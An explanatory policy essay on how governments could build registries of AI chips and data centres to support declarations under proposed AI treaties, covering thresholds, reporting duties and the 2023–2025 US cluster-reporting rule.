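# Domestic compute registries as the basis for national declarations under AI treaties

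## Why a country must count its AI computers before it can declare them

A compute registry is a government's facility-by-facility record of who holds AI computing hardware in its territory, how much they hold and where. Researchers who design treaties on advanced AI mostly start from hardware. Some would have each state file a national declaration listing the AI chips and data centres on its soil, which an international organisation (the treaty body) would then check. Private companies own much of this hardware and buy, move and scrap it for their own reasons, so a state that signed such a treaty tomorrow would first have to find out what hardware it had.

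A state that declares its AI computers without first counting them can break the treaty by accident. If inspectors find a large facility missing from the declaration, they can't easily tell whether the government hid it or didn't know about it.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models efficiently, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Developers of the largest models connect thousands of these chips into a cluster, a set networked closely enough to work on one task. They house the cluster in a data centre, which may be a whole building or part of one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide and think that only a small fraction of them house AI chips.

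AI chips have to be manufactured, housed and powered, while anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm in minutes. Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore argue, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that states can place verifiable controls on hardware more easily than on data or algorithms. It also helps that few plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips; Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20. They reason that if governments can account for nearly all the chips and confirm that those chips are being used for something harmless, then nobody is developing dangerous AI in secret.

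That reasoning gets weaker as software improves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has historically fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a cluster one twenty-seventh the size can train an equally able model three years later. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several distant sites. Both trends give a registry reason to cover smaller holdings over time by lowering its reporting threshold, the size above which an owner must report a cluster or facility.

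### One data centre's entry, from operator to treaty body

Take an invented company that runs a data centre with 10,000 H100s. It reports to its own government first: the address, the owner of the chips, the model, the number and ideally each chip's serial number. Scher and Thiergart describe a rule of this kind, under which operators register the chips they own, and the chips' locations, with a central regulator, and update the record when chips change hands. The office that receives the report is the national authority. It compares the report with whatever else it knows, queries anything odd and enters the site in the registry. (The US duty of 2023 to report large clusters, which the government revoked in 2025, covered only this stretch of the chain, from company to government.)

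When the treaty's declaration is due, the national authority compiles it from the registry. The declaration need not include everything in the registry. For example, a treaty might require each site's location and chip count but not the names of the company's customers.

The treaty body then checks the declaration. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, inspectors visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the chips that should be there. The sample can be small. If 500 of the 10,000 listed chips are gone, an inspector who picks 59 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, since 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95. If only 100 are gone, the same chance requires a sample of about 300, which is still only 3% of the listed chips. The method requires a list of individual chips, because inspectors given only a round number would have to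 count racks instead.

Chips can also be moved out the day after a visit. Where this is a concern, Scher and Thiergart propose adding security cameras and perimeter controls, which they say have precedent in nuclear arms treaties.

### Registries, surveys and statistics

A registry differs from the surveys and statistics that governments already gather on computing. It lists each facility, and the government updates it when a facility changes. In a survey, an agency asks companies a set of questions once, or once a year. A statistic is a national total, and the published figure usually doesn't identify individual sites.

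A country needs a registry to support a declaration that somebody intends to check, because inspectors need addresses. Suppose a country declares a total of two million H100-equivalents, meaning the combined computing speed of two million H100 chips. The treaty body could compare that figure with chip sales and might find it implausible, but it could not send inspectors to look for the difference, because the total doesn't show which buildings hold the computers. A registry does, and the country can still add up its entries to get the total.

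A survey is a harder case, because it can supply the opening inventory if answers are compulsory and cover each facility separately. Most registries would probably begin as surveys. But the answers go out of date. Suppose the invented company responds in January and sells 2,000 of its chips in March to a buyer in another city. Until the next round, the survey still lists the seller as having 10,000 chips and the buyer as having none. An inspector who arrives in June finds a fifth of the seller's declared stock missing, and a company that has done nothing wrong looks like a smuggler. A country could tolerate such errors if chips rarely moved, but it would still need a rule that sales and transfers trigger an update, which would turn the survey into a registry.

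### Correctness and completeness

A declaration needs to be both correct, meaning that what it reports is true, and complete, meaning that it reports everything it should. Both terms come from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors check whether a state has the material it declared and whether it has any that it did not declare.

An inspector can test whether the registry is correct by checking its serial numbers against the actual chips. To test whether it is complete for a known building, the inspector can pick racks at random and look up their chips in the registry. Neither method detects a building that is missing from the registry, so a declaration can pass every inspection and still omit the site that matters most.

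An undercount of a tenth at the invented data centre would be enough to hide a prohibited training run every month. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a well-run training job might get 40% of that. At this rate, 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the data centre's total, reach 10^24 operations in about 29 days.

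The count matters for the same reason even when inspectors care more about what the chips are doing. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), states must confirm both that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, they must account for all the work done in known data centres and check that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

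For the known data centres, Scher and Thiergart discuss a method called compute accounting. The operator logs its chips' work, inspectors verify the log, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days make 7.2 million chip-hours, and the prohibited run above needs about 700,000 of them, so the operator would have to explain more than nine-tenths of the total. That total is calculated from the chip count. If the registry omits 1,000 chips, the operator can account for every chip-hour in the total while using the missing chips for something else.

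Hidden sites are the harder problem. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a treaty could rely on searching for secret data centres, because AI chips are too easy to hide among ordinary computers, though they say searching may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter. They would rather track each chip from the factory onwards. The best evidence that a registry is complete would then come from comparing the chips that owners reported to it with the chips that makers shipped.

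### What the treaty proposals ask states to declare

Scher and Thiergart come closest to describing a national declaration. They propose that countries report the locations of data centres that house AI chips, identify and count the chips inside, and keep an updated registry of both. They recommend treating the chip as the main unit, with the data centre as a means of finding it. They rate a registry of chip ownership and location as having "high" feasibility within a year. They estimate that locating chips remotely, by timing their replies to a network of servers, would take two to four years.

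The registry's rating comes with caveats. The same study warns that the first count may be quite difficult, since millions of AI chips already exist and apparently nobody has tracked them centrally. It also assumes worldwide political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A government could plausibly have the legal duty, the form and the database in place within a year, but a complete registry would be much harder to achieve.

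Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, propose declarations that cover fewer sites but give much more information about each. Their scheme covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so most owners would be exempt. The declarations would describe how the chips were used, including which models, data and code they ran, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. A chip registry would provide the list of sites to watch, but most of the checking would remain to be done. For that, they propose six largely independent layers of evidence, including security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and whistleblower programmes. They consider the layers that rely on people the most readily available, and expect that states could evade the technical ones until research has advanced substantially.

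Harack and colleagues plan for a worse case, in which developers can split a training run across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Rules would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, and a registry of only giant facilities would miss much of the relevant computing. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The state under inspection would have to take part, they explain, because satellites and spies can reveal the broad outline of a country's investment in computing and power but cannot reliably show what the machines are calculating.

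The lowest threshold is in the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two ordinary AI servers. By the arithmetic above, they would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, which suggests how much margin the drafters wanted. To support this rule, a registry would have to cover university departments and small firms as well as the big cloud companies.

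Under the MIRI draft, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would combine mandatory reporting with supply-chain tracking, monitoring of power consumption, challenge inspections, whistleblowers and other methods. The draft rejects a purely voluntary system on the grounds that some owners would refuse to report and that, even among willing states, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Mandatory domestic reporting addresses the owners' refusal but does little about suspicion between governments, since a state can also leave chips out of a mandatory registry. This is presumably why the draft relies so heavily on other sources.

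Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, whatever their share of the world total. A treaty that only registered new chips as they left the factory would therefore miss a real risk, even though production is growing so fast that new chips will soon far outnumber existing ones. This seems right for a treaty with limits as strict as theirs, since 1,000 unregistered H100s can do the same amount of computation in a month however many newer chips are monitored. A treaty concerned only with the largest training runs at any given time could leave old chips unregistered and wait for them to become obsolete.

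Secure mechanisms on chips might also make the registry unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they could one day let a regulator govern a chip without knowing where it is. In 2024 they estimated that these mechanisms were at least two years away, and doubted that existing chips would withstand a determined state. Until somebody builds and tests the mechanisms, inspectors will have to visit the chips and will need a list to find them.

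### The diplomatic position in late 2026

No treaty in force requires a state to declare its AI chips or data centres. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). But when their leaders met in Shenzhen in November, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

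## What to count: chips, computing speed, power and who must report

A law that requires reports on AI hardware has to say how much hardware triggers the duty, and in what unit. A government could count chips of each model, add up their computing speed, or measure the electrical power they draw. The same building can be far above a threshold set in one unit and far below one set in another. The law also has to say who must report, since one company may own the chips, another run the building and a third do the computing.

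### Chips by model

Chip counts are the easiest figure to check, because the owner can take them from purchase records and an inspector can recount the chips in the racks. A count by chip model also stays accurate until chips are moved. But a threshold set as a number of chips goes out of date as chips get faster. It would treat 1,000 H100s the same as 1,000 of Nvidia's current Rubin chips, which are at least four times as fast.

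The model name has to be exact. Nvidia sells the H100 in several versions, and by the figures on the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, the PCIe version is about a quarter slower than the SXM version. "Chip" also needs a definition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, each Rubin package contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Nvidia first called its Rubin rack the NVL144, counting dies, and now calls it the NVL72, counting packages. If the seller reported dies and the buyer reported packages, half the shipment would appear to be missing.

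A list of covered models also encourages manufacturers to design chips that fall outside it. Nvidia built the H800 and H20 to fit under US export limits. Scher and Thiergart would use the export-control definition of an AI chip, which considers total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. They note that the US government has already had to revise this definition. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their draft sets its limit by computing speed.

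### Computing speed

For a site with one model of chip, the calculation is short:

computing speed = number of chips × peak speed per chip

For a mixed site, the authority does this for each chip model and adds the results. The peak speed must be at a stated precision and without sparsity. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and it helps only if the developer has arranged the zeros in a pattern the hardware supports. Nvidia advertises 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) for the H100 SXM at FP16, but that figure includes sparsity. The "dense" speed, without sparsity, is about 990 TFLOP/s at FP16 and 1,979 TFLOP/s at FP8.

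The US reporting duty of 2023 set a threshold of 10^20 OP/s. An owner reaches it with about 101,000 H100s at dense FP16 (10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14)), or about 50,500 at dense FP8. In a rule proposed in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department excluded sparsity and counted each multiply-and-add as two operations, but it did not specify a precision. A company with 70,000 H100s could therefore have argued that it was exempt by counting at FP16.

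The ambiguity is much larger for newer chips. Nvidia gives the Rubin a dense speed of 4 PFLOP/s (4,000 TFLOP/s) at FP16, 17.5 at FP8 and 35 in its 4-bit training format. The same threshold therefore takes 25,000 Rubins at FP16, about 5,700 at FP8 or about 2,900 at 4 bits. Halving the advertised speed also doesn't always give the dense one. The Rubin's advertised 50 PFLOP/s includes sparsity, and the dense equivalent is 35. The national authority would do better to publish its own table of dense speeds than to let each owner work from the manufacturer's advertised figures.

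A chip's value in H100-equivalents can still depend on the precision at which its speed is measured. Scher and colleagues define the unit as 990 TFLOP/s at FP16, or as 15,840 points of "total processing performance", which is dense speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits. The two definitions agree for the H100, which scores the same at FP16 and FP8 because halving the bits doubles its speed. But the Rubin scores 4,000 × 16 = 64,000 points at FP16 and 17,500 × 8 = 140,000 at FP8, so it could count as 4.0 or 8.8 H100s. The draft doesn't specify which precision to use, so its allowance of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitoring could cover three Rubins or only one.

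Precision also changes how dangerous a small cluster looks. The five-year estimate for 16 H100s to reach 10^24 operations is based on FP16 and 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume FP8 and 50% utilisation, which gives two years.

A fixed speed threshold catches more owners as chips improve. In 2024 the Commerce Department thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. Nvidia is now working with a Japanese company, Noetra, on a single project with 27,500 Rubins, which total 1.1 × 10^20 OP/s even at FP16. Catching more owners is arguably useful, since better training software lets the same hardware train more capable models.

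It is safest for the registry to store chip counts and calculate speed from them. Suppose the invented data centre adds 2,000 Rubins to its 10,000 H100s. It then has about 18,100 H100-equivalents at FP16 and 27,700 at FP8. Nobody can convert one total to the other without the chip counts. The authority also needs those counts to recalculate the total whenever the treaty body changes the unit, as China has already done in its national computing statistics.

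### Electrical power

Building operators and electricity companies know how much power a site can supply without inspecting its hardware, so power is a good way to find sites that might need to report. But it is a poor measure of AI computing, because most data centres do other work. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to uses other than AI. They also warn that a rule based on power would cover sensitive government sites that may have no AI chips.

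Estimating the number of chips from power use requires counting the power drawn by the whole server. Nvidia rates its DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, at up to 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip before data-centre cooling. The chip itself draws up to 0.7 kW, and the rest goes to processors, fans and networking. One megawatt of server power therefore supports about 780 H100s. Dividing by the chip's power alone would give about 1,430. Other authors use rounder figures. Scher and Thiergart allow about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or about 1.2 kW each, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) assume 1 kW per H100-equivalent in *How to Catch a GPU*.

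A power threshold permits more computing speed as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a 1 MW site could hold roughly four times as much computing speed after three years. Nvidia's current figures are consistent with this: it plans for 40,000 Rubins in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW each, so 1 MW supports 400 Rubins. These match the computing speed of about 1,600 H100s at FP16 and over 3,500 at FP8. An owner could replace its old chips with Rubins and gain computing speed without crossing the threshold.

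Owners could also reduce the power each chip uses. The H100's 700 W limit is adjustable, so a company can run each chip more slowly and fit more of them under the threshold. A law based on the rated capacity of the installed equipment, rather than the electricity it draws, would prevent this.

### Four thresholds compared

The table converts four thresholds into numbers of H100s. EU reporting starts at 500 kW. The 1 MW threshold is an illustrative round number. Scher and Thiergart give 5 MW as an example of the size above which a country might have to report its data centres. The conversions use 990 TFLOP/s and 1.275 kW per H100, and 4 PFLOP/s and 2.5 kW per Rubin. If a power limit covered the whole building, fewer H100s would fit within it because cooling would use some of the power.

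| Threshold | Approximate H100-equivalents, using H100s | Server power, using H100s | Rubins that would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 OP/s (US duty of 2023) | 101,000 at FP16; 50,500 at FP8 | 129 MW at FP16; 64 MW at FP8 | 25,000 at FP16; 5,700 at FP8 |
| 1 MW | 780 | 1 MW | 400 |
| 500 kW (EU) | 390 | 0.5 MW | 200 |
| 16 H100-equivalents (MIRI draft) | 16 | 20 kW | 4 at FP16; 2 at FP8 |

The highest threshold is more than 6,000 times the lowest. Two other treaty proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison fall in between. One would require licensing from 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s at FP16), and the other from 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000).

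There is a decent case for starting with a low reporting threshold. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a registry is cheap to run and that a few multinational companies, which already keep records for export controls, hold the vast majority of data-centre AI chips. If smaller holdings later turned out to be dangerous, the government would already know where they were.

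That argument is strongest for the big companies, which would have to file under any of these thresholds. Lowering the threshold mostly adds small owners, whom outsiders have trouble finding. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They explain that at about 1,000 H100-equivalents, a facility's cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. So a low threshold costs little to administer but depends heavily on small owners reporting honestly.

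### Splitting a cluster to stay below the line

Suppose a company has 120,000 H100s and must report any cluster above 10^20 OP/s at FP16. A single cluster containing all the chips would reach 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s, so the company would have to report it. If the company instead built two clusters of 60,000 chips, each would be well under the threshold and it would not have to report either.

One answer is to treat connected machines as a single cluster. The US proposal of 2024 did this for machines linked at more than 300 Gbit/s, including machines linked only through other machines, so a chain of small groups would have counted as one cluster. An owner could still avoid this rule by linking two halves of a cluster with a slower cable. The MIRI draft's test is harder to avoid because it groups chips that meet any one of three conditions: they have more than 25 Gbit/s between servers, they sit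 in the same place, or they work together on a task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would count as a cluster even with no cable between them. The draft also forbids owners from breaking up a cluster, or rotating chips among sites, to avoid monitoring.

Network tests get weaker as developers learn to train models over slower connections. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that spreads 100,000 H100s over 20 data centres, with 5,000 in each. They think a government set on cheating could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%. Each site would have only a twentieth of the US threshold in computing speed, but it would draw about 6 MW, so a 1 MW threshold would catch all 20. The state would need about 130 sites to stay under 1 MW and at least 6,250 to stay under the MIRI limit, and splitting the chips on that scale would be expensive and hard to hide.

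A common-ownership rule would count all the chips that a company and its subsidiaries hold in the country. It would catch a company that spread its chips over 20 sites, but not one that put each site in the name of an apparently unrelated firm. A shared-campus rule would count all the chips at one location, whoever owns them. It would catch those unrelated firms if their sites were next to each other, but the law would have to define a campus, perhaps by a common fence or grid connection. A registry could apply both rules and require a report when either total passes the threshold, though neither rule would stop a government from hiding its own chips.

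### Owner, building operator or cloud tenant

In a colocation building, the operator provides space, power and cooling, and its tenants own the servers. Suppose three tenants in one building own 4,000, 3,500 and 2,500 H100s. If the law makes owners report holdings above 5,000 chips, none of them has to report, although the building holds 10,000. A shared-campus rule fixes this only if somebody tells the tenants that their combined holdings exceed the threshold, and the operator is the obvious one to do so. Leasing causes another gap, because the legal owner may be a finance company that doesn't know where the chips are.

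If the operator files instead, the government gets one report per building that reliably states its address and power capacity. But the operator may not know which chips are in its tenants' locked racks. The EU's data-centre reporting already depends on operators for information about tenants' equipment.

A cloud tenant, which rents computing time on somebody else's chips, is the worst choice for counting them. If one developer rents 10,000 chips until the middle of a quarter and another rents the same chips afterwards, each will report 10,000 and the total will be 20,000. No tenant will report chips that sit idle all quarter. The tenant does know best what the chips are doing, which would matter for a treaty that restricts certain kinds of training.

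Two countries could also count the same chips. The US proposal covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, including the foreign branches of American companies. A cluster run by one of these branches in Japan could have appeared in both American and Japanese records. If declarations cover the clusters on a state's territory, each national authority has to leave out those abroad, even when a domestic company owns them.

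The most workable arrangement is probably for owners to report their chips and for operators to file a shorter report with the address, power capacity and tenants' names. Only the owners' figures would go into the national total. The operators' reports would show which owners had failed to file. Cloud companies could keep customer records and hand them over if the treaty required it.

### The minimum fields of an entry

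For each cluster, Scher and colleagues ask for the location, the type and quantity of chips, serial numbers where available, and the connections between chips. The rules on ownership, campuses and power need a few more fields. A useful entry would contain at least:

- a permanent facility number, the street address and the coordinates
- the legal names of the chip owner and the building operator, and their parent companies
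- the exact model and version of each chip, and the number of packages
- the serial number of each chip
- whether each chip is in use, in storage, broken or awaiting disposal
- the speed of the network inside the site and of its links to other sites
- the rated power capacity of the space that houses the chips
- the date of the count and, for chips that have moved, the date and the other party.

Registries should record model names and serial numbers in the makers' own format. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that manufacturers report their production, specifications and sales to an international body. Inspectors could match those reports to a registry's records only if both identified chips in the same way.

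The register records each chip's condition so that an owner cannot write off working chips as broken. Under the MIRI draft, broken chips count as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. States would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any chips are moved.

The authority should calculate computing speed from the chip model and the number of chips rather than ask owners for it, so that owners cannot report the speed at whichever numerical precision suits them.

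## The US duty to report large computing clusters, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on AI. Section 4.2(a)(ii) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports had to give the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster, which is much the same information that a registry needs.

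The order also supplied an interim definition of a large cluster, for use until the Commerce Department wrote its own. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

- its machines were all in a single data centre
- a network faster than 100 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through other machines
- its theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 operations per second.

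The order doesn't explain the speed figure, but the figure fits the threshold for AI models, whose developers had to report any training run above 10^26 operations. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 OP/s would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds (about 12 days) at full speed, or in 29 days at 40% of the maximum. The clause therefore covered hardware that could train a reportable model in about a month, which in 2023 meant at least 50,000 H100s.

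The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct industry towards national defence. Section 705 of the Act allows the President to demand reports and records from any person, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. This power had already been delegated to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) explains that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys, each of which led to a long report on a single industry. BIS had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994, but an open-ended duty to keep reporting was new.

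The order was addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, who "shall require" the reports, so the duty to report probably applied only to cluster owners that the department contacted.

### The survey of January 2024

The order gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024. BIS sent a mandatory survey two days before the deadline. In a later Federal Register notice, it described the recipients as companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health.

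So BIS chose the survey's recipients based on their models, although the order's cluster clause applied to anyone with the hardware. A company that trained its own models in its own data centres would have received the survey. BIS might have missed a cloud company that rented all its chips to other developers, a finance company that bought chips to lease out, or a trading firm that used chips for its own research. Some customers of the cloud and finance companies presumably did answer, but they would have known only about the chips they rented.

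Public accounts of the survey differ slightly on which companies it covered. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (29 January 2024) stated that developers of the most powerful systems now had to report their safety tests and "must likewise report large computing clusters". Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* stated that "compute providers" had answered as well as developers. Both could be accurate, since several of the biggest cloud companies also develop models, but neither establishes whether any company that only rented out chips had to answer.

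Outsiders could not settle the question, because Commerce didn't say which companies had to respond. Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked how agencies carried out the order, noted that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo did not explicitly mention clusters when she announced the survey. The White House counted the cluster clause as implemented, but Stanford HAI rated it "in progress".

SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, later suggested several changes to the questionnaire (SIIA 2024). The questions it discussed were all about models, such as which benchmarks to report and what role outside evaluators play. This is weak, indirect evidence that the survey neglected hardware, since a trade association would naturally focus on the questions its members found hardest.

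The survey may have missed few clusters, because so few were large enough to count in early 2024. But it covered only one point in time, and BIS called it a "pilot" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release that announced its plan for regular reports.

### The rule proposed in September 2024

BIS published the proposed rule on 11 September 2024. It would have required anyone it covered to tell BIS every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations and any new cluster above 10^20 OP/s, including those planned for the next six months.

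The proposal changed the order's definition of a cluster. It dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre, which would have stopped companies from avoiding the reporting duty by splitting a cluster between two buildings with a fast link. It also raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which would have exempted, for example, a cluster whose machines were connected at 200 Gbit/s.

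To illustrate the timetable, suppose the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025 and a company planned to receive a cluster of 120,000 H100s that August.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The company emails BIS to say that it plans to acquire the cluster. It did not have to do so in January, because August was more than six months away. |
| 1 May (for example) | BIS sends its questions. |
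| 31 May | The company's answers are due, 30 days later. |
| 14 June | If BIS found the answers incomplete on 31 May, a corrected version is due, 14 days later. Clarifying questions have a limit of seven days. |
| 15 July | The company files its next quarterly notice, which still lists the planned cluster. |
| 15 October | The company reports that it has acquired the cluster. |
| 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027 | If the company has no new cluster or large training run to report, it files seven quarterly nil returns. |
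| After 15 July 2027 | The company files nothing until it has something new to report. |

The last row is a serious problem for a registry, because the cluster might still be running in 2028. The order covered anyone who "possessed" a cluster, but the proposed regulation covered only the events of "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. On a literal reading, a company that already had a large cluster when the rule took effect, and bought no more, would never have had to report it.

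BIS may not have intended this. In its introduction to the rule, it said that a company would keep filing for as long as it met the reporting requirements and would report changes since its last filing. But the regulation itself didn't clearly say so, and three trade associations raised the issue. SIIA asked whether companies had to keep reporting clusters in continuous use. In *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked whether a company had to report a cluster again after listing it in an earlier quarter. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, proposed that owners simply confirm each time that the cluster was still operating. CCIA wanted to save its members work, but its proposal would also have given BIS a current list of clusters with very little effort.

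Another gap was that selling a cluster was not one of the listed activities. If the invented company had sold its 120,000 chips, 20,000 to each of six buyers, none of the buyers would have reached the threshold. BIS would have had no sign that the chips had moved unless it asked the seller.

The proposal also said surprisingly little about what BIS would ask cluster owners. It listed four topics that the questions had to address:

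- the training of models, and how developers protected that training
- who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected them
- the results of safety tests
- other information about the safety and reliability of models, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns.

None of the topics mentions a cluster's location or capacity, although the order required both and BIS repeated that requirement in its introduction. BIS could still have asked about both, because its questions under the regulation "may not be limited to" the list. But an owner who read only the regulation would not have known which hardware records to keep.

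### The comments from industry and campaigners

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024. MIRI, whose staff later wrote the draft treaty with the 16-chip limit, asked BIS to add a fifth topic on the "location, capabilities, usage, and security" of clusters (MIRI 2024). This would have covered the number of chips of each type, the speed of the connections between them, power use, planned expansions, and any hardware sold in the past six months, with the buyers' names. MIRI also wanted cloud companies to identify large customers that stayed below the threshold, in case they were deliberately avoiding it.

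The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, went further and asked for a registry. Its comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), proposed that BIS register the individual processors in every large cluster in the country. Data centres would report the models and numbers of their chips, chipmakers would report large sales, and owners would report resales, so BIS could have checked the reports against each other. But the proposal kept the order's definition of a cluster, so the registry would have covered only the very largest clusters, and only those within a single data centre.

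Most of the industry comments were about workload. BIS estimated that the survey would take the companies above its thresholds 5,000 hours a year in total. For the maximum of 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two weeks of one person's time every quarter. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber all called this much too low, though none gave its own figure. The Chamber said a company would need to involve the teams that run its computers, build and test its models, forecast customer demand and handle legal matters. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber once a year.

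The trade associations may well have been right about the hours, but the cost would still have been small for companies of this size. If the true figure were ten times higher, at 3,333 hours per company, and each hour cost $200, the bill would be about $670,000 a year. The chips in the smallest reportable cluster cost at least $1.5 billion, over 2,000 times as much. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) likewise called the costs minimal next to those of developing large models or running clusters. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but very few could have afforded to cross either threshold. Much of the work the Chamber described was about models, so a hardware inventory alone would probably take less time.

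The argument over how often companies should report is more evenly balanced. MIRI supported quarterly reports and wanted companies to report unplanned training runs promptly, for example within a week. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also asked for reports between quarters. Models can change quickly enough to justify reporting this often, but a building with 50,000 chips changes more slowly. For the hardware alone, two reports a year would probably be enough if owners also had to report every large sale or move when it happened.

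Supporters and critics agreed that the data needed better protection. BIS wanted companies to send their notices by email. SIIA warned that even encrypted attachments would be at risk if the sender emailed the password separately and an attacker got into the inbox. It suggested a secure government portal, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing service. The trade associations also wanted BIS to state that the reports were exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The Defense Production Act already restricted disclosure, but BIS had not described how it would keep the files secure.

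The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) objected to any use of computing power as a trigger for reporting, since a small model can be more dangerous than a large one, and called for thresholds based on what models can do. This objection is reasonable for the rule on models but has little force against the rule on clusters, because a government has to measure its hardware to know how much it has.

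The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian organisation, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that the Defense Production Act was an emergency law, that AI was not an emergency, and that indefinite reporting would deter innovation and endanger trade secrets. Bullock found the legal part of this argument weak. He wrote that nothing in the Act limits section 705 to one-off surveys, and that Congress has defined "national defense" to include areas such as critical infrastructure and energy production. He also thought a lawsuit unlikely, because the companies with the best standing to sue didn't seem to want one. Anthropic had asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer, and OpenAI had asked for standardised questions, but neither had opposed mandatory reporting itself.

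According to Bullock, OpenAI asked BIS to use the reported information only to ensure the availability of safe and reliable AI. If BIS had agreed, a company could later have objected when the government used its report to prepare a treaty declaration for an international body. IAPS, by contrast, asked BIS to set criteria for sharing safety-critical information with other organisations.

### Whether the rule could have supported a declaration

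BIS's draft rule could have supported a declaration only under a treaty limited to a few very large clusters. Even then, BIS would have needed to ask for each site's address and chip inventory, neither of which the rule listed.

The threshold was far too high for the treaties researchers have proposed. A cluster just under 10^20 OP/s, running at 40% of its maximum speed, would take about seven hours to perform the 10^24 operations that the MIRI draft sets as its limit for a training run. The proposal by Baker and colleagues would cover the use of thousands of chips for several months, and a company could do that many times over without approaching the American threshold.

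The reports might also have left out the government's own computers. The rule applied to citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States and entities organised under American law. It did not mention federal agencies, so it is unclear whether a national laboratory or a military data centre would have had to report. A treaty partner would probably care more about those sites than about most others.

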